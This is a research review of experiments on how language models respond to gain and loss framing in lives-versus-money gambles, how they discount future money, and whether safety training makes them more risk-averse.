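The models' results with cards differ between the four goods. The next table shows how often each model took the safe option under loss wording, out of 90 runs with two, three or four cards (89 runs for GPT-4o on money). Under gain wording, every model took the safe option in at least 85 of 90 runs for every good, so a low number in the table means a large framing gap.

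| Model | 400 people die (odds 1 in 3) | 400 units of equipment lost (odds 1 in 3) | $400,000 lost (odds 10–50%) | 400 hectares lost (odds 10–50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66 | 89 | 90 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 87 | 87 | 89 |
| Qwen3 235B | 76 | 83 | 90 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73 | 70 | 88 | 85 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46 | 46 | 78 | 62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40 | 53 | 19 | 47 |

Five of the six models took the safe option less often when people would die than when money would be lost. GPT-4.1, for example, always accepted the sure loss of $400,000 but gambled in 24 of 90 runs to avoid 400 certain deaths. GPT-4o mini took the safe option more often when people would die. Its framing gap for money was 79 points, the largest in the table.

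Wording appears to matter more for lives in most models, but this may not be because lives are at stake, since the two gambles also differ in their odds. The outbreak gamble is worth the same on average as the safe option, whereas the value of the fund gamble depends on where its odds lie between 10% and 50%. It would preserve $60,000 on average at 10%, $300,000 at 50%, and $180,000 at the midpoint of 30%, which is less than the guaranteed $200,000. A model could reject this gamble because the odds look slightly worse, or because it avoids unknown odds, without having any special attitude to money.

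The results for the other two goods, equipment and forests, support this suspicion. The equipment gamble has exact odds and the forest gamble has vague ones, and five of the six models took the safe option more often for the forest. The difference was one to three runs for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3, but 15 for Gemini and 16 for Llama. The vague odds are the most likely reason, though the models might also treat forests and equipment differently.

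In the fairer comparison of deaths with equipment, where the odds are the same, the models disagree:

- GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took the safe option much less often for deaths, by 23 and 28 runs. These differences are far too large to be chance variation between runs.
- GPT-4o mini took it 13 runs less often, which is borderline, and Qwen3 took it 7 runs less often, which could easily be chance.
- Llama 4 Maverick took it equally often for both, and Gemini 2.5 Flash took it slightly more often for deaths.

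Llama's equal scores are informative because wording had a large effect on its choices. It took the safe option in 90 of 90 runs when outcomes were described as people saved and in 46 when they were described as people dying. For equipment, the figures were 88 and 46, so the effect was about as large as it was for lives.

Equipment isn't money, but we can still roughly compare lives and money if we assume that the difference between forest and equipment comes entirely from the vaguer odds, and that vagueness has the same effect on the other two goods. Llama took the safe option 36 percentage points more often for money than for deaths, and 18 points more often for forest than for equipment. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves 18 points that the odds don't explain. The same calculation leaves 26 points for GPT-4.1, 30 for GPT-4o, 12 for Qwen3, zero for Gemini, and 17 in the opposite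 direction for GPT-4o mini. These assumptions are strong, particularly because the text of the cards also differs between scenarios, but the calculation gives some reason to think that the raw comparison with money exaggerates the role of lives.

The paper gives counts by scenario only for the runs with cards. Other researchers could work out the no-card figures for each good from the individual answers, which are in a public repository, and the published totals already set some limits on them. Without cards, GPT-4.1 took the safe option in all 120 runs with gain wording and in 46 of the 120 with loss wording. Each wording had 30 runs per good, so money, equipment and forest together made up 90 of the loss runs. At most, all 46 safe choices came from those 90 runs, so the average framing gap for these three goods was at least 49 points. With cards, their gap fell to 0 or 1 point, and nearly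 all of the model's remaining framing gap came from the scenario about deaths.

Loss wording affected GPT-4.1's choices about the other goods as well as lives, but extra information reduced the effect more slowly for lives. The published gaps imply that GPT-4.1 accepted the 400 deaths in 17 of 30 runs with two cards, 23 with three and 26 with four.

### Familiarity with a famous experiment

Chandramouli and Gernand suggest that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o may have responded to a pattern from their training data. The outbreak closely resembles the Asian disease problem, which appears in many textbooks along with the typical human answers. A model that had learned this pattern might gamble when told that 400 people would die, but have no learned tendency to gamble over municipal equipment.

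Familiarity with the scenarios can't explain all of the framing effect in these models, since GPT-4.1 also had a large average gap on the three less famous scenarios when it saw no cards. Payne also found large differences between gain and loss versions of scenarios written for that study. But models might have learned a more general rule from descriptions of framing experiments, that subjects avoid risk when outcomes are worded as gains and take risks when they are worded as losses. They could apply that rule to money, lives or any other good.

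Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested these possibilities on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Bose used both the textbook disease problem and an invented scenario with the same structure but no medical content. Some prompts presented the choice as a routine task, while others told the model which psychological effect the experiment was about. The framing gaps, in percentage points, were:

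| Scenario | Effect not named | Effect named |
|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 2 | 62 |
| Invented, non-medical | 2 | 79 |

When the prompt didn't name the effect, the model nearly always took the sure option under both wordings, even in the disease problem. Naming the effect produced a larger gap between the wordings than humans show. The gap was 17 points larger for the invented scenario than for the disease problem, whereas it should have been larger for the disease problem if the model were only repeating the statistic it had read. Bose concludes that recall of the textbook result doesn't explain the gap, although the model may still have been acting out what a framing experiment is supposed to show. The comparison uses only one pair of scenarios, so some other detail could account for the 17-point difference.

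Adding one more sentence to the prompt could reverse the effect. When Bose described the model as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others, the gap when the prompt named the effect went from 62 to −32 points for the disease and from 79 to −46 for the invented scenario, so the model gambled more often under gain wording. It is hard to interpret the gap as a settled attitude to losses when one sentence about character can change its sign.

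These results make it look important that Chandramouli and Gernand told every model in their prompts that it was a participant in a decision-making study. This hint is much weaker than naming the effect, but it may have encouraged some of the six models to answer as a typical participant would, and they didn't test a version without it. The hint was the same for every good, so it can't by itself explain why GPT-4.1 treated deaths differently from equipment. The hint and familiarity together could explain the difference if the model recognised only the outbreak as part of a well-known experiment.

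Another difference is that Bose tested a reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whereas Chandramouli and Gernand used no reasoning models in the four-goods experiment and switched off Gemini's thinking step. The near-zero gaps in Bose's routine tasks fit Ge and colleagues' finding that wording barely affected reasoning models in numerical gambles. The gaps of 27 to 79 points may therefore be a poor guide to recent models that reason before they answer.

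### "Die", "lost" and "at least"

Another possible explanation is the word "die". The gain version of the outbreak says that 200 people are saved and doesn't mention the other 400, while the loss version says that 400 people will die. For money, equipment and forest, the loss version says only that something is "lost", which is much milder. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o might react strongly to a plain statement of certain deaths. Similarly, in the dispute over *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o mini stopped choosing $30 over a rescue once the prompt said that the person would die.

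The cards leave this explanation open because they never use the word "die". On the worst-case card for the outbreak, 400 people "are not saved". Researchers could test the explanation with loss versions in which 400 people "will not be saved", or with versions that replace the people but keep an equally vivid verb, such as 400 animals will die or the storm will destroy 400 ambulances. If GPT-4.1 gambled as often for the animals as for the people, its behaviour would depend more on the mention of death than on human lives.

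People's answers also depend on what each description includes. In three studies, DeKay (2024) asked participants about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, using nine gain descriptions and nine loss descriptions. In most of the 81 possible pairs, the two descriptions gave different information, and the size and even the direction of the framing effect depended on which two were paired. The framing effect could therefore be larger for lives than for money if writers tend to mention deaths in only one version but are more consistent in what they include about money.

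David Mandel's point that people may read "200" as "at least 200" also applies to the loss version. Data Colada, a blog about behavioural research, explains that "400 people will die" can mean at least 400. A reader who expected 200 to 300 survivors under the gain wording would expect about 250 on average, more than the gamble's average of 200. If the same reader expected 400 to 500 deaths under the loss wording, that would leave about 150 survivors on average, fewer than the gamble. A risk-neutral reader would then always choose the sure option under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording.

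Mandel's remedy for the ambiguity is to add the word "exactly". Jones and Steinhardt used that word in their prompts, where exactly 200 people would be saved or exactly 400 would die, and GPT-3 still had a gap of 49 points at chances below one half. This is fairly strong evidence that the ambiguity wasn't the main cause of the gap in that model, although a single adverb may have had little effect on GPT-3.

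The ambiguity is also unlikely to explain the leftover effect in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. With three or four cards, both models opened the worst-case card in at least 94% of runs. For the outbreak, this card gives the worst result of the sure program as 400 people not saved, so a model that had read "400 people will die" as "at least 400" would have seen that no more than 400 could die. With four cards, GPT-4.1 still chose the gamble in 4 of 30 runs for deaths, but never for money or forest.

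A model might gamble out of fairness, without misreading anything. The card on who is affected says that the safe program helps a known group of 200 people, and an official could reasonably prefer to give all 600 the same chance. GPT-4.1 opened this card in 7% of runs with two cards, 44% with three and 72% with four, but over the same range it became less willing to gamble on the deaths. If the card did make it more willing to gamble for the sake of fairness, other cards had a larger effect in the opposite direction.

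The size of the stakes doesn't obviously explain the difference either. Losing 400 lives is far worse than losing 400 pieces of equipment, and Mikaelson and colleagues found that several models became more cautious as dollar gambles grew. If that pattern held here, the models should have taken fewer risks with lives than with equipment, yet GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took more. However, those dollar gambles involved only gains, and larger losses might have a different effect.

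That leaves familiarity and the explicit mention of death as the better explanations for these two models. The data can't separate their effects because the death version of the outbreak is both the most famous scenario and the only one that uses the word "die". Neither explanation would necessarily reflect a view about how much risk to take with human lives.

### Gain and loss wording in advice

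People are more likely to ask a chatbot whether to accept a treatment or make an investment, given a single probability, than to ask it to choose between two public health programs. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of question in October 2026 with the 240 decisions mentioned earlier. One prompt might say that a treatment has a 60% chance of leading to a positive health outcome, and its counterpart that the treatment has a 40% chance of not leading to one. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

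Across seven models, switching between gain and loss wording changed the answer in 32.4% of 6,644 matched groups. The answer reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%, so a test that counted only reversals would have missed nearly all of the effect. The most common change, in 1,301 groups, was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. In another 681 groups, "yes" became "uncertain".

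The models' rates of change were:

| Model | Matched groups in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is surprising because it was one of the reasoning models that behaved consistently in Ge and colleagues' numerical gambles. A likely reason for the difference is that the advice questions contain a probability but no payoffs. A model can't calculate the expected value of "a positive health outcome", so it has to judge whether the action sounds worthwhile, and wording can influence that judgment. If so, a reasoning model that is unaffected by wording in the disease problem might still be affected by it when a patient asks about surgery.

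Zhang and colleagues did not report separate results for health, finance, careers and legal rights. With 60 decisions per area, four probabilities and seven models, their data contain nearly 1,700 matched groups each for health and finance, which would be enough to detect a sizeable difference between the two. The 32.4% is an average across areas, so it doesn't show whether the wording matters more when health is at stake than when money is.

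They then tried two remedies on three of the models, using 32 of the decisions in a more conversational style. Without a remedy, the wording changed the answer in 34.2% of comparisons. An instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore the positive or negative phrasing reduced this to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in a standard sentence, such as a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of none, reduced it to 6.7%. For comparison, repeating the same conversational prompt changed the answer in 7.1% of cases.

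Rewriting the gain and loss prompts as the standard sentence worked because it gave them the same words, so only random variation could make the answers differ. It is still a practical remedy, because software can rewrite a user's question before the model reads it. The instruction better tests whether a model can disregard wording by itself, and it removed only about a third of the effect.

An equivalent remedy for comparing lives with money would be to state what happens to all 600 people and to the whole $600,000. The gain and loss versions would then be identical, so any remaining difference between lives and money would have to come from something else, such as the stakes or the subject.

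Zhang and colleagues' study also complicates the comparison with the disease problem because its effect runs in the opposite direction. Loss wording makes models more willing to gamble in the disease problem, but it made them less willing to recommend the uncertain action in the advice questions. Prospect theory explains the first result by people's readiness to take risks to avoid a sure loss, but the advice questions don't mention one. A simpler explanation that would fit both results is that models may avoid whichever option has the grimmest description. In the disease problem, that option is the program under which 400 people will certainly die, and in the advice questions it is the treatment or investment that might fail.

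## Whether models discount future lives and health as they discount money

Like a person, a model could consistently discount money at 5% a year and lives at a much lower rate. Researchers have measured models' discount rates for money many times, with results that differ about tenfold, but nobody seems to have published a rate for lives or health.

### Early results and the hyperbolic curve

In the first measurements, models looked extremely impatient. In 2023, Goli and Singh found much higher discount rates in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than in people. GPT-3.5 tended to choose the earlier payment no matter how large the later one was.

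In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model found as good as $1,000 now. If that sum was $1,250 after a year, a dollar a year away had a weight of 1,000/1,250 = 0.8. They then fitted exponential and hyperbolic curves to the weights, leaving out models whose choices were too inconsistent. For GPT-4o, the hyperbolic curve fitted closely and the exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic fit also improved as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues took this to mean that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

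A hyperbolic discounter can be very impatient, so that conclusion doesn't follow from the shape of the curve. With k = 1 per year, a dollar in five years is worth 17 cents today, compared with 78 cents for an exponential discounter at 5%. The hyperbolic discounter gives less weight than the exponential one to every date in the next 93 years.

The claim is more plausible when an exponential and a hyperbolic discounter treat short delays alike, because the hyperbolic one then gives more weight to the distant future. But the experiment's longest delay, five years, is too short to tell them apart if they are fairly patient. In place of $100 today, an exponential discounter at 5% a year would require $127.63 in five years, and a hyperbolic one with k = 0.05 would require $125. The amounts they require differ greatly at 50 years.

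GPT-4o's discount curve might also come from descriptions of human discounting in its training data. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model was offered 20 cents in four weeks or a smaller amount in one week. It chose the later payment once the earlier one fell to 16 cents, and its written explanation included the claim that people often discount hyperbolically. Its training data evidently described this pattern, so the model could have imitated it, but the explanation doesn't establish what caused the choice.

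### Rates of about 5% in newer models

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. For a one-year delay, the later sum ranged from $101 to $120 in one-dollar steps. They asked each question 20 times, swapping the options in half the trials, and found the yearly interest rate that best matched the answers. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

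| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5 each discounted at nearly the same rate at every delay, as an exponential discounter would. Both also scored at least 0.95 for consistency at each delay, on a scale where 1 means that a single rate explains every choice. Adding a user's name to the prompt made almost no difference in the six models that Fish and colleagues tested with 36 names, although a name is a much smaller change than a rewording.

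GPT-4o's discount rate fell from 12.7% at one month to 5.7% at one year. Hyperbolic discounting also produces a falling rate, but this fall is steeper than the simple hyperbolic formula allows. Fitted to GPT-4o's one-month answer, the formula predicts that it would require about $113 after a year, whereas it accepted about $106.

A flat charge for the trouble of waiting fits better. A chooser that required 5.5% a year plus 60 cents for any wait would have measured rates of 12.6% at one month, 6.7% at six months, 6.1% at one year and 5.6% at five years, all close to GPT-4o's. Fish and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the high one-month rates. In one trial, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month, partly on the grounds that $5 was too little for the effort of keeping track of a future payment.

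Researchers could test this explanation by changing the size of the payments. If the immediate sum were $1,000, a 60-cent charge would hardly matter, and the measured one-month rate would fall from 12.6% to 6.2%. The design in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) would suit this test because it multiplies both payments by the same factor, which keeps their ratio fixed.

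A rate near 5% may just be a model's estimate of the return the user could earn elsewhere. Gemini's explanations also included the value of having cash available and the risk that the payer might default. None of these reasons is pure time preference, so the rate is a poor guide to how a model would discount future lives.

### The same wait at 5% or 58%

A different test gives much higher rates for money. The Kirby questionnaire has 27 choices between a small sum today and a larger one weeks or months later. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave it to several models and estimated k in the hyperbolic formula. Claude and Gemini both had a k of 0.0016 a day, compared with 0.013 for people in an earlier study, so these two models appear about eight times as patient.

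To compare these figures with the yearly rates, we can work out how much a chooser wants for giving up $100 today. With k = 0.0016 and a delay of 365 days, the answer is

100 × (1 + 0.0016 × 365) = $158.40

which is 58% more, whereas a 5% rate asks for only 5% more. The next table does the same for other delays, treating the rates from *EconEvals* as continuously compounded.

| Wait | Claude 4.5 Opus in *EconEvals* | Claude and Gemini on the questionnaire | People on the questionnaire |
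|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $0.48 extra | $4.87 extra | $40 extra |
| 6 months | $2.63 | $29 | $237 |
| 1 year | $5.23 | $58 | $475 |
| 5 years | $34 | $292 | $2,373 |

The two tests give results that differ roughly tenfold for the same good. People's results also depend on the method: Hardisty and Weber's participants wanted 58% more to wait a year, about an eighth of what the questionnaire implies. On its questionnaire score, Claude therefore looks far more patient than people against one human benchmark, but no more patient against the other.

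The upper limit on the offers in *EconEvals* doesn't explain the gap. A model that would wait a year only for $158 or more would have refused every offer, since they stopped at $120, but Claude 4.5 Opus began choosing to wait at about $105. Extrapolating from the questionnaire's shorter delays to a year doesn't fully explain the gap either, because it is just as large at one month.

One question in the questionnaire offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days, a return of about 6% a year, and no other question offers a noticeably lower return. Someone with a 5% annual discount rate should therefore wait every time. Claude and Gemini must have taken the immediate money in several of these choices to score 0.0016, which conflicts with a 5% rate.

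Some of the difference may come from the models, since Rios-Sialer and colleagues don't give versions for "Claude" and "Gemini". The prompts differ too, because Fish and colleagues told the model to choose for a user and to think the decision through, whereas the main version of the questionnaire asked for a direct answer. The questionnaire is also coarse, and gave Claude, Gemini and the small open model Qwen3-8B exactly the same score.

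Changing the method can alter the result even for a single model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues took the 27 questions and adjusted the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate sum, until the model switched its choice. Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025 on the standard questionnaire but a median k of 0.018 with this method, which raises the extra payment for a year's wait from 91% to 657%. When it reasoned before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, with the explanation that the money today would be useful for immediate needs.

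Such odd answers may be specific to small models. The same researchers asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. The money had to arrive within one to five years, so the larger payment would come too late. A newer version of Qwen3-4B still picked the larger payment about half the time. The Claude models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the $20,000 in at least 95% of cases.

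The tenfold gap is a serious problem for comparisons between goods, so researchers need to ask the same set of questions about each good. Suppose a researcher measured a 5% rate for lives with questions like those in *EconEvals* and compared it with Claude's questionnaire result for money. Claude would seem to discount lives much less than money, even if it treated both identically.

### When there may be no discount rate to measure

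Some models' choices don't fit any sensible discount rate. A model that discounts future money should be more willing to wait when the later payment is larger, and less willing when the delay is longer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a later payment of about $25, $55 or $85 and a smaller immediate one. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

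This may be partly because the questions were too easy for a patient model. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a model should wait up to about ten months to get $25 instead of $24. If the delays were shorter than that, it should always wait, and any pattern in its few other answers would be noise. A flat result can therefore come from either a very patient model or one with no consistent attitude to delay.

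Discount rates inferred from a longer task are even harder to interpret. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had mostly small open models act as an unemployed worker who gets a job offer each day. The worker can accept the offer and earn that wage every day from then on, or decline it, collect a benefit for the day and get another offer tomorrow. The more patient a worker is, the higher the wage they should hold out for.

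The researchers used the lowest wage a model would accept to estimate its discount factor, β, the value of a dollar tomorrow relative to a dollar today. For example, suppose the benefit is $100 a day and each new offer is equally likely to be $150 or $250. A worker who finds accepting $150 exactly as good as waiting has a β that satisfies

150 = 100(1 − β) + 200β

so β = 0.5. Anyone more patient should decline $150, because a day on the benefit costs only $50 and gives an even chance of earning an extra $100 every day.

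Average β ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 across models and varied widely between versions of the task. Presenting the task as a job search rather than the sale of a financial asset raised β by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4.

Taken literally, these values are implausibly low, since a β of 0.8 per day makes income ten days away worth only 11% of income today. The job-search prompt also told the model to maximise its lifetime income, so it had no reason to discount beyond the stated chance of dying each day. The low values probably arise more because the model struggled to work out when to stop searching than because it was impatient. A similar task about when to use a limited stock of vaccines could make a model seem indifferent to future patients when it had only planned badly.

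### How an attitude to risk can look like impatience

A future payment may never arrive, so a measured discount rate can partly reflect an attitude to risk. Suppose two agents who value a dollar equally now or in a year choose between $100 now and a 95% chance of $110 in a year. The first is risk-neutral, so it values the later payment at $104.50 and waits. The second follows Buchak's theory with the risk function r(p) = p², so it values the later payment at 0.95² × 110 = $99.28 and takes the $100.

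Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), found that risk and time preferences were linked inside several models. They derived a pattern of internal activity from prompts that led to cautious or risky answers, and used it for activation steering. Steering a model towards risk-seeking lowered its discount rate, making it more patient, and steering it towards risk aversion raised the rate. They note that people show the opposite correlation, since more risk-averse people tend to be more patient.

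The models' pattern makes sense if they treat delayed payments as uncertain, since a model that is less averse to uncertainty will then be more willing to wait. Cook and colleagues tried a similar intervention in the job-search task, where waiting carries a risk of dying before a better offer comes. Steering Phi 4's attitude to risk changed its estimated patience over a wide range, but steering Gemma 3's had no effect on its patience.

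This connection could distort a comparison between money and lives. Mikaelson and colleagues found that several models were more cautious with a person's tokens than with their own. If the same caution applied to future rescues, a model might prefer to save people now because it treated the later program as less likely to work. Its measured discount rate for lives would then be high even if it valued people in every period equally. To avoid this, researchers have to state in the question that both programs are certain to work, or vary the chance of success separately from the delay.

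### Income and longevity in GPT-5.4

The published discount rates for models all seem to concern money. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) briefly surveys research on models' time preferences and mentions no study of lives or health. So short a survey could easily have missed work in medical or environmental journals, but there is no well-known result on how models discount lives, health, pollution or the climate.

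The closest evidence concerns the value of a longer life. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. One person in a pair might earn more while the other lived longer. The researchers started with 28 stories and randomly varied details such as household income, good health, hardship at work and age at death, which ranged from 60 to 90. From choices across thousands of pairs, they could estimate how much income people and the model would give up for a longer life.

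GPT-5.4's answers predicted a person's choice better than another person's answers did. The researchers estimate that it identified the option most people preferred in 86% to 92% of pairs. When it chose without reasoning first, the dollar values it put on longevity and on hardship at work were within 50% of the human estimates. It could not have memorised the human findings, because they were still unpublished when it made its choices.

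The close match is encouraging for research methods because people and the model answered the same questions. A 50% error is small next to the tenfold gap between the two tests of patience. But the model's task was to choose as people would, so its success shows how well it can predict Americans' preferences about their own lives. A model could predict those preferences accurately and still recommend something different to a health ministry.

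Researchers can't infer a discount rate from the stories either, because the choice is between two complete lives, with no option to receive a benefit sooner. The extra years come at the end of life, so discounting could affect their value. At a 5% discount rate, a 20-year-old would value a year lived at 75 about a fifteenth as much as a year lived now. But someone might also value those years less because they expect to be ill or lonely. Even if researchers could separate these reasons, the result would apply to the timing of benefits within one life, not to a choice between different people.

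The dollar values models give depend on who is paid and how the question is worded, so pricing future lives in dollars wouldn't solve the problem. He et al. asked models how much compensation a user should accept for an hour's delay, changing only the user's country. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers averaged $2.30 for African countries and $6.60 for European ones. Mistral Large 3's continental averages ranged from $9 to $18, but after one rewording it gave the maximum of $25 for all 193 countries. If a model priced a life differently at two dates, the difference could come from its assumptions about income at those dates, even if it valued the people equally.

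### A matched test

A direct test would use the same delays, numbers and wording for every good. Each prompt could say that both plans are certain to work, that they cost the same, and that nobody can achieve the later benefit in any other way. That last detail matters because some of the people in Cropper and colleagues' surveys chose to save lives now on the assumption that technology would save the others later. The questions might be:

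- **Money:** Plan A gives a town's residents $100 million this year and nothing in 25 years. Plan B gives them nothing this year and $200 million in 25 years, after inflation.
- **Lives:** Under plan A, 100 residents survive who would have died this year, and 200 other residents die in 25 years. Under plan B, the 100 residents die this year and the 200 others survive.
- **Health:** Plan A prevents 100 cases of a painful year-long illness this year, and 200 cases occur in 25 years. Plan B prevents the 200 later cases but not the 100 earlier ones.
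- **Pollution:** Plan A keeps 100 tonnes of a pollutant out of a river this year, and 200 tonnes enter it in 25 years. Plan B keeps out the 200 tonnes but not the 100. The pollutant breaks down within a year.

A model with a 5% discount rate would switch plans when the later number reached about 339, and one that gave equal weight to every date would switch just above 100. A model with the questionnaire's k of 0.0016 a day would switch at 1,560. The later numbers should therefore run into the thousands, and they should start below 100 in case a model gives the future extra weight.

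For money, a second version could say that the residents must spend the payment in the year they receive it. If the measured rate fell sharply, much of the original rate probably came from the chance to invest. The size of the dollar payments should also vary, since a fixed premium for waiting would raise the measured rate more for small sums. A "no preference" option would help identify models that are indifferent when both numbers are 100.

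One set of questions still wouldn't be enough, because the rate for money depends so much on the method. Suppose a model's discount rates were 5% for money and 1% for lives in one format, and 58% and 12% in another. The levels would be unreliable, but the rate for money would be about five times the rate for lives in both formats, which would be good evidence that the model treats money and lives differently. If lives had the lower rate in one format and the higher rate in the other, the difference would more likely come from the questions.

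## Whether safety training makes models more cautious, and about which goods

After a model learns to predict text, its developers usually train it further to be helpful, honest and unwilling to cause harm. This safety training might also change its attitude to risk, since a model that learns to avoid harm could easily learn to avoid losses too. The effect could be the same for every good, or larger for lives and health than for money. If safety training moved a model's risk premium from −5% to −15% for both dollars and lives, the model would become more cautious about both, but no more cautious about lives than about money.

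### Training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

The main evidence that safety training increases caution comes from Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*. They gave 50 models five tasks and repeated each task 100 times:

- The model says whether it is risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving.
- It rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.
- It has $10 and decides how much to put into an asset with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake.
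- It picks one of six options, which range from a sure payoff of 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70.
- It divides money between risky and safe assets in a realistic investment scenario.

These tasks concern money or risk in general. None of them mentions lives, health or the environment.

Models with higher ratings for safety and ethics tended to make more cautious choices. That could be due to other differences between the models, so the researchers also trained five of them (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral) on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, so a model that had been investing $5 of its $10 would then invest between $4.60 and $4.90. Some models with more thorough training invested nothing. The extra caution persisted even when the prompt told the model to be risk-loving.

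The effect can be much larger in a model with little earlier safety training. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), an earlier version of the same research, tested Mistral 7B, which mostly described itself as risk-neutral. After training on all three qualities, the model called itself risk-averse 98% of the time and invested less.

Some of the apparent caution may be lost ability. The researchers had the Mistral models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and score each company's likely future investment. The average score fell from 0.124 to 0.050 after training for harmlessness alone, and to 0.001 after training on all three qualities. The last model's scores no longer predicted investment on their own. That model might have become very pessimistic, or the training might have damaged its ability to do the task.

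The $10 task is also ambiguous about whether the winnings include the stake or come on top of it. If they come on top, each dollar invested gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model should invest everything. If they include the stake, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average, and it should invest nothing. Training could therefore reduce investment by changing how a model interprets the offer, but this can't explain the results of the other tasks.

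Another difficulty is that almost any further training might alter a model's choices. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models to take on the character of someone who looks after a small-town mineral museum. The character description didn't mention risk, but after the training Google's open model Gemma-4-12B chose the safer option among money gambles 22% of the time, up from 10%. The rates for the other three models changed by less than 6 percentage points. An effect of harmlessness training is more convincing when it is clearly larger than the effect of irrelevant training like this.

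### Base models and their finished versions

Researchers can also compare a base model with the version its developer has trained to follow instructions. That training usually includes some safety training, but it also teaches the model to answer questions and do what the user asks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the safety training.

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if this happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible flip adds $1 to the expected value (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, and so on), so the expected value is infinite, yet people offer only small sums to play. The models also made small bids, with a median of $10 or $20 depending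 on how much randomness the researchers allowed in their answers.

Three Qwen models came in both a base and an instruction-tuned version. The tuned version bid less in 25 of 48 comparisons, the same in 18 and more in 5. This fits the idea that later training makes models more cautious about money, although three pairs from one company are a small sample.

Huang and colleagues then changed the game to find out why the bids were low. One variant stops after 20 flips, which reduces the expected value to $21. At the higher randomness setting, 26 of the 28 models bid in line with that figure, although the median bid for the unlimited game was $10. At least twelve models must therefore have bid more for the limited game, which never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less. Consistent risk aversion would not produce those bids. The models may have learned that the usual answer to the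 famous puzzle is a small number, then switched to calculating the expected value when it was finite.

Tuning lowered bids more often than it changed how models responded to variants like this one. The researchers classified each response as human-like, calculating or in between. In 30 of 42 comparisons, the tuned version stayed in the same category as its base version, either calculating or in between. Calculating responses fell from 17 to 8, but most of the models that changed moved only to the middle category. A lower bid after tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model's attitude to risk has changed.

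In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) found a small drop in risk tolerance in two other pairs. They used a 13-question personal finance scale on which higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. The table also shows the scores when the prompt encouraged boldness or caution.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Bold prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
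| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

Under the neutral prompt, all four models stayed in the scale's "average" band. Tuning had a much larger effect on how far they moved when asked to be bold or cautious. This seems to conflict with Ouyang and colleagues' finding that their trained models stayed cautious when told to be risk-loving. The difference may come from what the training rewarded. Developers train finished models to follow all kinds of instructions, whereas training on harmlessness examples may teach a model to resist some of them.

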